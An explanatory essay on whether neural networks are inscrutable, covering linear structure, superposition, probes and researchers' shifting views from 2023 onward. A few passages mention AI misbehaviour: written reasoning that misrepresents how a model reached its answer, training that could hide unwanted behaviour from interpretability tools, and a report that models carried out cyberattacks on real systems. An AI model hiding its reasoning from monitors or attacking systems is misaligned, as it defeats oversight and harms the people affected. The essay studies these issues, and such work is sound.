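# Are Neural Networks Inscrutable? Linear Structure and the State of Interpretability in 2023 and Since

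## What "linear" and "understood" mean for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the error. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights or more. Nobody writes down the rules by which such a network turns a question into an answer. Interpretability is the attempt to find those rules. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to work out the actual computations inside trained networks.

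By 2023, experiments had repeatedly found information inside networks in a very simple form, as directions in space that basic linear algebra can pick out and alter. One essay that year even called networks almost linear. Yet the people who built the largest networks said that nobody knew what those networks compute. Whether the findings contradict that claim depends largely on the words "linear" and "understood", each of which covers several different claims.

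### From input to output

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed non-linear function to each sum. The layer's output is h = g(Wx + c), where x is the list of inputs, W the weights, c a list of constants and g the non-linear function. A common choice of g is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers in h are the layer's activations. They form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, and each coordinate of a hidden layer's activation vector is called a neuron.

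A network with two neurons is enough to show what g is for. Take two bits, a and b, and ask for their "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), solves the problem like this:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
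| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No linear function of a and b can compute XOR. For any formula of the form ua + vb + c, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the values at (0,1) and (1,0), but for XOR the first total is 0 and the second is 2. Adding more linear layers doesn't help, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear, so the whole stack is equivalent to a single layer.

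Without the ReLUs, the little network's output becomes 2 − a − b, which is still correct for three of the four inputs but gives 2 instead of 0 for (0,0). The ReLUs change only one number in the table, h₂ at (0,0), from −1 to 0, and XOR depends on that change. So a network can be linear nearly everywhere and still depend on the places where it isn't to compute the right answer.

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, add one more element. The input is text that a program has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a vector of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe that vector as a residual stream: a running total that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Each stage of the network has two parts. An attention layer copies information from one token's stream into another's,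 and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") applies the same kind of multiply, add and bend step as the XOR network. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The final vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have written. Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors call this a deeply linear structure, and it is linear in the sense that layers read from the stream and write to it through linear operations. But each layer also applies non-linear operations between reading and writing, so what it writes is not a linear function of what it read.

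### Why having every weight is not enough

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on any input and get the output, so in that sense nothing about it is hidden. The XOR network has nine numbers, counting the constants (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0), but a reader who saw only that list would have to do some work to discover what it computes. Running the network on all four possible inputs would be enough to find out. Nobody could run a language model on every possible input, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts just ten tokens long.

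Knowing how a network was trained is of limited help in understanding it. According to the textbook chapter, the training data specify what the last layer should produce but not what the layers in between should do; the learning algorithm determines how those layers are used. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the same point about language models, whose training objective of predicting the next token reveals little about how they do it. Training also tends not to produce tidy weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, could in principle find the whole-number XOR solution above, but according to the textbook it usually would not.

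Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. An engineer can inspect every machine instruction in the program and may still need months to work out what it does and why. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the same things from a network's weights, with the added difficulty that no source code ever existed.

### Three claims that go by the name "linear"

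One claim, that *the output is a linear function of the input*, is false for any useful network, as XOR shows. In a linear model, each input's contribution is independent of the other inputs, so the word "not" can't reverse the effect of the word after it. A network built from ReLUs is linear only in pieces. The output follows one linear formula as long as the same neurons stay switched on, and the formula changes when a neuron switches on or off. If a and b can take any value, the XOR network outputs a + b while the sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − a − b once it exceeds 1. A large network has an enormous number of such pieces.

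A different claim is that *networks store features as directions*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French", and a direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. The claim is about how a single layer represents features, and it doesn't specify how the network computes them from the previous layer.

People also say that *trained weights can be added or averaged*. Engineers who merge models average the weights of two trained networks number by number, hoping to get one network with the abilities of both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets model merging aside as a separate subject, because merging combines trained models in one set of weights, while the paper is about many features inside one network. Averaging does not always work. If we swap the two neurons of the XOR network, along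 with their output weights, the result still computes XOR perfectly. If we then average the swapped and unswapped versions, both neurons become ReLU(a + b − 0.5), each with an output weight of −0.5. For the input (0,1), the averaged network returns −0.5 instead of 1. When averaging does work, we learn something about how the two sets of weights relate to each other, but little about whether either network is simple inside.

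Much discussion of linearity conflates these meanings. Evidence that features are directions does not support the claim that a network's output is close to a linear function of its input.

### Features as directions

The claim about directions has a name, the linear representation hypothesis, and a compact form:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₙ(x)·wₙ

Here h(x) is the activation vector for an input x. Each fᵢ(x) is a single number, the strength of feature i in that input, and each wᵢ is that feature's fixed direction. If w₁ stands for French, a French sentence should push the activations a long way along w₁ and an English one should not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the hypothesis into two claims: activations decompose into features that make sense independently of one another, and each feature is a direction. The paper adds that the strengths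 fᵢ(x) are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and that only the step from strengths to activations is linear.

The XOR network fits this description well. At the input, a and b are the two coordinates. At the hidden layer, "both bits are on" is h₂, "at least one bit is on" is h₁ − h₂, and XOR is h₁ − 2h₂, so a linear formula can compute each of these three properties from the hidden layer. The step that put XOR into linear form had to be nonlinear. It also maps the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) to the same hidden point, so no method can recover from the hidden layer which of the two bits was on.

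Elhage, Hume and their co-authors argue that networks would favour directions because they are convenient to read. A neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations below it, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step. The network would need extra layers to decode any other format. This argument makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't show that it holds everywhere. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that directions best describe every concept in a network, from a weak one that covers only some concepts. They find good support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

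The hypothesis itself is also imprecise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and a representation that looks non-linear can often be described as linear using stranger features. They considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which is too broad, or as any property that humans understand, which is too narrow because a protein-folding network might rely on chemistry nobody has noticed yet. They settled, loosely, on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) objects to assuming linearity at all, on the grounds that networks are non-linear and a method that assumes linearity will yield only a partial understanding of how they work.

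### More features than dimensions

Some neurons stand for a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, proper names and bits of programming language, depending on the context. Because of neurons like this, a network can't be understood one neuron at a time.

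The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. For example, a plane can hold three features, represented by three arrows of length 1 that start at a common origin and point 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is how far the activation extends along its arrow.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
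|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two readings should be zero but are −0.5. This error is called interference, and it occurs because the features overlap. Here a ReLU removes it because the unwanted readings are negative, so three features fit into two dimensions without error. When two features are active, the ReLU still picks out the correct pair but outputs each at half its strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the activation is identical to the one for no features. As Shi and colleagues note of this example, no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

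The scheme is therefore useful if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks would learn it during training. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow layer and reconstruct the list with a ReLU, and they varied how often each feature was zero. In one case, the network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions. The experiment showed that superposition happens in such small networks,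 though the researchers called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

Superposition would certainly be useful in large transformers, where many neurons share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream. Still, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features lie at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The features are still at right angles, so they are not in superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

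Superposition can make features hard to read with a linear tool even when they are stored linearly. Suppose two features each occur, independently, in one input out of a hundred, and are stored in opposite directions on a single line. By the formulas in Shi and colleagues, a ReLU reading recovers about 99 percent of the variation in each feature, since it errs only when both occur together. The best linear reading recovers 50 percent, however rare the features are. The storage is still linear in the sense of the hypothesis, because each feature has its own direction. A poor linear reading is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. Such cases are one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

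### Four grades of understanding

"Understood", like "linear", needs a careful definition. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels by the evidence they require. Four coarser grades are enough to address whether networks are inscrutable.

1. *Reading a feature.* Someone can tell from the activations whether a property is present. The standard tool is the linear probe, a linear model trained to predict the property from the activations. In the XOR network, h₂ is a perfect probe for "both bits are on". But a probe can succeed on things the network has no evident use for. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, researchers puzzled over language models in which probes could read the XOR of unrelated properties, such as whether a statement is true and whether "banana" appears. Some suspected a by-product of interference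 between features, others that models compute many combinations early on in case one proves useful.

2. *Changing behaviour through it.* Someone alters the feature and the output changes as expected. Steering does this by adding a vector to the activations as the network runs. Activation patching replaces part of one run's activations with those from another run, to test what that part causes. Patch h₂ from the input (0,1) into a run on (1,1) and the XOR network returns 2, so h₂ evidently matters. The result does not reveal how h₂ gets its value, or whether other parts share its job. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal in chatbots: a direction that switches refusal on and off need not be the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents it.

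3. *Explaining one computation.* Someone identifies a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out a particular computation, and can say what each part contributes. For XOR: h₁ counts the bits that are on, h₂ notices when the count reaches two, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first. Such an explanation earns trust through its faithfulness, that is, how closely it matches what the network does when someone puts it to the test. This one predicts that the input a = b = 0.5 will give 1, and it does, although that input lies outside the four cases the network was built for.

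4. *A complete account.* Someone can do this for everything the network computes, including how the computations interact, with no unexplained remainder that affects behaviour.

The last two grades are the same in the XOR network, because it does only one thing, but they differ greatly in a language model. Barez and colleagues observe that even a verified mechanism may be one of several that together produce a behaviour, and that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token.

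Features stored as directions help most with the first two grades, because probing and steering are linear operations and work to the extent that the hypothesis holds. An explanation must also cover the non-linear steps, and knowing the format of the activations before and after such a step is not enough to know what happens in it. For example, someone could know exactly where a network represents a, b and their XOR without knowing how it computes the XOR from a and b.

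A network that nobody has explained yet may still be explainable. We can tell that a network is unexplained from researchers' results so far, but showing that it can't be explained requires an argument that also covers methods no one has invented. Such an argument might prove that no short, accurate description of the network exists, or that its concepts have no counterpart in human thought. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts by defining a concept without requiring that people can name it. But they describe the present limits of mechanistic analysis, including incomplete explanations and poor scaling, as open challenges and "not fundamental barriers". Even a network with no short description could be understood. If it had memorised a million unrelated telephone numbers, no summary could be much shorter than the full list, but every entry could be clear.

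## What researchers said in 2023, and what they say now

Part of the case that neural networks are inscrutable is that the people who build them say so. These people are likely to know what has been achieved so far, because interpretability is a small field and a method that explained a whole language model would be hard to miss. They are less reliable about what will be possible later. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes a 2021 competition in which experienced forecasters, with access to experts and money at stake, predicted how well language models would do on two tasks in each of the next four years. Within a year, the models had passed the forecast for 2024. Those forecasts were about capabilities, but there is no obvious reason to expect predictions about interpretability to be better.

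### What the builders reported in early 2023

Bowman's April 2023 paper makes eight claims about language models. The claims reflect views that, to the best of his understanding, were fairly common among the researchers who had been developing the models, mostly at private companies, though he did not poll anyone. One is that experts cannot yet interpret the models' inner workings. Bowman writes that researchers had coarse tools for testing whether a model represents a few specific kinds of information, but no technique that could satisfactorily lay out the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind an output.

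Another of the eight claims is that language models often learn representations of the outside world. Bowman's evidence includes models whose internal representations of colour words closely match human colour perception, and models that learned a board game from lists of moves and came to represent the state of the board. The two findings that seem to clash appear a few pages apart in his paper, and he does not treat them as a conflict. Finding the board inside a model is reading a feature, but he reports that researchers lack an account of how a model uses such information to produce its answer.

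Bowman gives several reasons why that account is hard to get. Techniques that at first seemed to offer insight had often turned out to be severely misleading, and a model's own written reasoning does not reliably match the process that produced its answer. His strongest reason is the size of the models. A large model has hundreds of billions of connections and uses some of them many times on a single piece of text, so any precise explanation is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". This is a much stronger claim than the "not yet" of his headline. We can largely rely on Bowman for the state of the field in 2023, but whether to accept his prediction depends on his argument for it.

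Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, was more hopeful. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from February of that year, Olah (2023) recalled a colleague telling him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". He thought people treat the task as either trivial or impossible, when it may just be very hard. He guessed that reverse engineering any interesting network would be harder than reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. He planned to understand small portions rigorously and grow outwards from there. Superposition worried him most, because he thought that until researchers understood how features overlap, a network could always produce some behaviour that nobody had anticipated. Three months later, in *Interpretability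 Dreams*, he listed scalability as a further challenge, so he expected work to remain even after superposition was solved.

Others doubted that interpretability research would help much even if it succeeded. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacked the usual accounts of how the research would make AI safer. He had feedback from several people in the field, including Neel Nanda, who had co-written the 2021 paper on the residual stream. Segerie said he had erred toward overly strong claims to start a discussion, so the essay is a better guide to the objections than to how firmly anyone held them. It also addresses a different question from Bowman's, since research could make a network perfectly legible and still come too late or help with the wrong problem.

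### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

By then, a harsher phrase than any of Bowman's had caught on at LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, and others called large networks "giant inscrutable matrices", after the rectangular arrays that hold the weights. Those who used the phrase usually argued that developers should look for another way of building AI that people could follow, because gradient descent fills these arrays with numbers that nobody can read.

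The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that the matrices are not what makes neural networks hard to interpret. Every generally intelligent system we know of consists of a very large number of simple connected units, and decades of attempts to build one some other way have failed. 1a3orn grants that this isn't proof, but it suggests that we may have to choose among systems of this kind, and matrix arithmetic on a digital computer is about the easiest of them to study. Brain cells are much harder to follow because they fire at different times, and in an analogue device even reading the strength of one connection could take a lot of work.

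The reply's central claim is that GPT-4 is hard to interpret because of what it learned. People write about a vast range of real and imaginary things. Any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent a similar amount, and would be about as hard to understand, whatever it was made of.

1a3orn calls this obvious and does not test it. A direct test would need a system as good as GPT-4 but built on different principles. Some later evidence suggests that the subject matter is not the only source of difficulty. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares two generations of circuits in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A well-known 2022 circuit in an ordinary small language model has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and leaves out the MLP layers. Gao's team trained new models from scratch with most of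 the connections removed, and could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The behaviours differ, and Gao admits that explaining a model built to be legible is somewhat different from explaining an existing one. Still, how a network is trained seems to affect how hard it is to explain. The sparse models are also made of matrices, so 1a3orn was right on that point.

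The essay closes with an imaginary astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, complains of the "giant inscrutable movements" of the stars and suggests trying another approach. Kepler found his laws using those tables. 1a3orn concludes that inscrutability is a fact about the observer. This is a fair warning about the word "inscrutable", but the comparison doesn't fit well with the rest of the argument. Kepler could replace the tables with three short laws because planets move in a simple way. If a language model is hard to read because it holds knowledge about the entire world, no one should expect three laws to replace it. 1a3orn concedes that the lack of an easier alternative doesn't make the matrices easier to interpret.

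### The case that networks are almost linear

In the same month as Bowman's paper, another essay argued that networks are almost completely linear inside and might therefore soon be quite understandable. Its author listed fifteen pieces of evidence and called them circumstantial.

Some of the evidence concerns activations. Image generators have directions in their internal space for properties such as "wearing sunglasses" or "long hair", and moving along one produces recognisable pictures with more or less of that property. Linear probes recover a good deal of information from activations, and one method finds a direction related to truth without labelled examples. Researchers can often remove a concept from a network by erasing a few dimensions. They can also use the logit lens, which applies a language model's final read-out step to its middle layers, to get sensible guesses at the next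 word.

Other items on the list concern weights. Hobbyists merge image generators by taking weighted sums of their parameters. The changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights can be added together, and averaging the weights saved at several points in training gives a better model than using the last set. Adding and averaging weights is a separate matter from how a network stores its features. The list is therefore less impressive than its length suggests, though the remaining items are still substantial.

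The author concluded that anyone who found the right directions could measure, amplify, remove or mix features at will, and might build a lie detector for language models. The author expected superposition to still hinder a full understanding of circuits, but saw few other obstacles. The author also thought AI safety researchers had been wrong to treat networks as an enemy to contain, when they could use the networks' linear structure to their advantage.

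The essay also suggested half a dozen reasons why training might produce linear structure. One of them, that perhaps people can only notice linear features, would undermine the rest. Researchers would then keep finding linear features while missing everything else, and the danger would lie in what they missed. Training a model to satisfy interpretability tools could make this worse by pushing unwanted behaviour into forms that the tools don't detect. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure how much of a network's behaviour is left over after they account for all the linear features they can find, since even a long list of successes wouldn't show what they had missed.

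Readers of the essay raised both the obvious objection and some less obvious ones. One reader called the evidence a non sequitur and proposed a test of the claim itself. If f is the network, a linear f would make

f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y)

equal to zero for any two inputs, and an almost linear one would keep it small. The XOR network fails badly. With x = (1,0) and y = (0,1), the result is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, when the outputs themselves are only ever 0 or 1. The author agreed that the map from input to output is clearly non-linear, and explained that the claim was about the space in between. One non-linear function encodes the input into a space of features, another decodes the features into an output, and inside that space adding and scaling do roughly what one would hope. Pressed on how far this holds, the author guessed that networks are about 90 percent linear in their features, and called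 the number completely uncalibrated.

It is unclear whether the ninety percent is a share of the features, of the variation in the activations, or of the network's effect on its output, and these shares could differ. Another reader worried that linear algebra is the tool machine learning researchers know best, so they would look for problems it fits. A third had measured the direction that best encodes a concept at different layers. It seems to turn slightly at each layer, and two such directions fifteen layers apart had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which is an angle of more than 60 degrees. Each layer may be linear, but researchers would have to find the directions again every few layers.

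The clarified claim is close to the linear representation hypothesis, and it has held up much better than the conclusions the author drew from it. The author predicted that little would remain to be solved once superposition was, and this has since been partly tested. Sparse autoencoders let researchers separate millions of overlapping features, and several of those researchers became less confident of reaching a full understanding. But sparse autoencoders only partly solve superposition, so the author could fairly reply that the prediction's condition has not been met.

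### The debate since 2025

Twenty-nine researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups published a review of the field in January 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that developers need not understand the mechanisms behind a model's capabilities and in almost all cases do not. According to a note on the review, it does not necessarily reflect every contributor's views, but so many specialists would be unlikely to sign such a statement if one of their groups had a substantial counterexample. Unlike Bowman, Sharkey and colleagues define their terms. They say that understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The second criterion may be much easier to meet, since finding a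 direction that controls one behaviour might already count, whereas predicting a language model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs would take a nearly complete account of it.

Three months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known statement of this kind in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its medium-sized models, but he suspected that even a small model might hold a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3 percent. He would still bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and he said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That goal was more modest than a complete account of how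 models work, just as doctors can find a tumour with an MRI scan without knowing how the brain works.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott replied in May with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not forecast by following individual molecules. They add that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with about a paragraph, or a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If so short an explanation existed, somebody could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made the same point in 2018 about systems that recognise pedestrians: if there were simple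 rules for the job, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. A short summary could still capture the main patterns, but it would lose the rare cases, where Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of the danger lies.

They also judge the returns from a decade of work "roughly nonexistent", citing a series of methods that generated excitement and then disappointed. That is too harsh. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts lists practical gains that grew out of interpretability findings, including better image models and better alternatives to the transformer. But these are improvements in building networks, and most aren't evidence about whether anyone can explain what a large network is doing.

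Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity spread across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison. The method largely uses linear structure. Hendrycks, one of the firmest critics of reverse engineering, is therefore confident that researchers can read and change directions inside a network, and he sees no tension between the two positions.

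Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, holds the same combination of views. According to MATS, a research programme where he mentors, he became more pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering in mid-2024. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but said actually work. He also said that the idea of fully understanding a model ["hasn't really panned out"]. That December, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, partly because of disappointing results on practical tasks. They now choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, before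 inventing new ones. Nanda's testimony deserves extra weight because he spent years on the approach he was giving up.

Gao published his defence of full understanding the same month. He compares a mechanistic explanation to a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program run step by step. Without one, programmers insert print statements and guess, and each guess can leave several false assumptions in place. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ a lot from present ones, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. But he says every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures that he and others can devise, so researchers have to use less strict ones. Although he thinks full understanding "might not even be possible", he believes the potential benefit justifies trying.

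Gao and Nanda mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what to work on. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues, with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio among their senior advisers, wrote that people still do not understand how neural networks work. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it may widen as models grow. Their survey treats the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations, each with trade-offs.

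Anthropic, the company most closely identified with the ambitious programme, has also changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction. Among his reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that models have carried out real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems, and someone has to work out why. These are reasons not to wait for a full account, but they don't imply that one is impossible.

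Some researchers have become more modest in their claims, but in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons are understandable after all. *I Can See Everything* reports that some OpenAI staff called this claim historic, while Gao called it "fine". Dean Ball admires Cammarata's work, but wrote in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) that interpretability is very far from solved.

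An interpretability researcher who says that nobody understands the models is also making a case for more interpretability research, and Amodei's essay asks for it. But Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want less money to go to mechanistic interpretability, describe the present in the same way, so the description is probably accurate. Researchers' forecasts are less reliable. Cammarata left the field a pessimist and came back an optimist, while Nanda became more pessimistic.

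### Could an AI do the explaining?

Bowman's argument from size is the only claim from 2023 that would settle the question permanently. He infers the complexity of any precise explanation from the number of connections, but that number alone doesn't justify the inference. If we replace the neuron h₁ in the XOR network with a million copies, each with a millionth of the original output weight, the network gains about three million connections, yet the old explanation needs only one more sentence. A network's size sets an upper limit on how complex its explanation has to be, and the actual complexity depends on how much of the network is repetition.

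Hendrycks and Hiscott's version is stronger because it relies on how much a model has learned. They make a good case that no paragraph could explain a language model completely. But few explanations of large things fit into a paragraph, or into one person's head. Software engineers maintain the Linux kernel by looking up the parts they need, though none of them remembers all of it.

The reference work for a language model would be very long, though. A person who read one feature label every ten seconds, eight hours a day with no days off, would need about 29 years to get through Amodei's 30 million features and about 950 years for a billion, and the labels would not explain how the features interact. A machine would have to write or read the whole thing, and Anthropic already uses AI systems to label features. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that a person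 needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and suggested that AI might help with longer ones. By May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues had a method for generating descriptions of activations in ordinary language (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

Bowman's warning that models' explanations can be systematically misleading also applies when an AI writes the explanation of a network. Gao describes a way to check such an explanation without reading every page. Researchers replace the network's real activations with ones simulated from the explanation alone. If the network performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters, at least for the inputs tested.

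A commenter on Gao's post explains why that last condition is serious. The commenter dismisses the idea that a person could know everything about a model because, as Bowman says, the world is very detailed and the model inherits much of that detail. A weaker standard would only require the person to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it, and that again involves the whole model.

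This applies to some questions much more than to others. If the XOR network had a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(a + b − 10), with an output weight of 1,000, that neuron would stay at zero for all four ordinary inputs, so an explanation that ignored it would pass every test on them. Such an explanation would give a correct answer to why the network returns 1 for the input (0,1), but a wrong one to whether the network ever returns more than 1, because it returns 991 when a + b is 11. Safety questions are often about whether a model would ever do something, and no sample of well-explained cases is enough to answer those.

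The commenter also doubts that researchers can reach the weaker goal of answers that are well supported but not certain. When a researcher switches off part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, which makes it hard to establish what that part was doing. However, this is a practical difficulty that better methods could reduce. An AI could also search a network for neurons like h₃ far faster than a person could, although people would then have to trust the search.

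Bowman's argument therefore rules out a precise and complete account of a large language model that a single person could take in, but it leaves open whether a person could get reliable answers to particular questions from an account that only machines have read in full. Under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, getting such answers could count as understanding, provided they let the person predict what the network will do.

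## What linear probes can read from a network

Much of the evidence that researchers can read information from a network comes from linear probes. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue the information in language networks, such as grammatical categories and sentence length. By 2023, researchers were also probing for maps, dates, board positions and truth, and the results gave the linear representation hypothesis much of its credibility.

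### How researchers train and check a probe

To build a probe, researchers collect inputs with known labels, such as sentences marked as French or not French. They run the network on each input, save the activation vector h at some layer, and train a separate, much smaller model to predict the label from h. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a property that is either present or absent, a linear probe has the form

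p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a direction, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. A property with several possible values needs one direction per value. To predict a quantity such as a year, the probe leaves out σ and uses w·h + b as its estimate.

Researchers then score the probe on inputs they kept out of its training. The simplest score is accuracy. Another is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When the probe predicts a quantity, the usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

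A probe may score highly because the network represents the property, or because the probe has learned to work it out from something else in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe can learn any task if the activations preserve the whole input. They proposed a check and tried it on ELMo, a language network from 2018. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in ELMo's training would have taught it these tags, so a probe that got them right must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

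| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags, but far better at memorising random tags. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one learned 71 percent of the random tags.

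This check also has a weakness. The random tags depend only on which word is present, and a language network certainly represents that, so some of the control accuracy comes from the network rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe looked unselective because it scored 74 percent on random tags, although another of the paper's tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise its answers needs many bits, even if it ends up accurate.

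Researchers now often design the control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studied small networks on formal tasks, probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, while most of the real probes reached almost 100 percent. It is therefore hard to attribute the results of the better recent studies to the probe learning the task itself.

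### The Othello board

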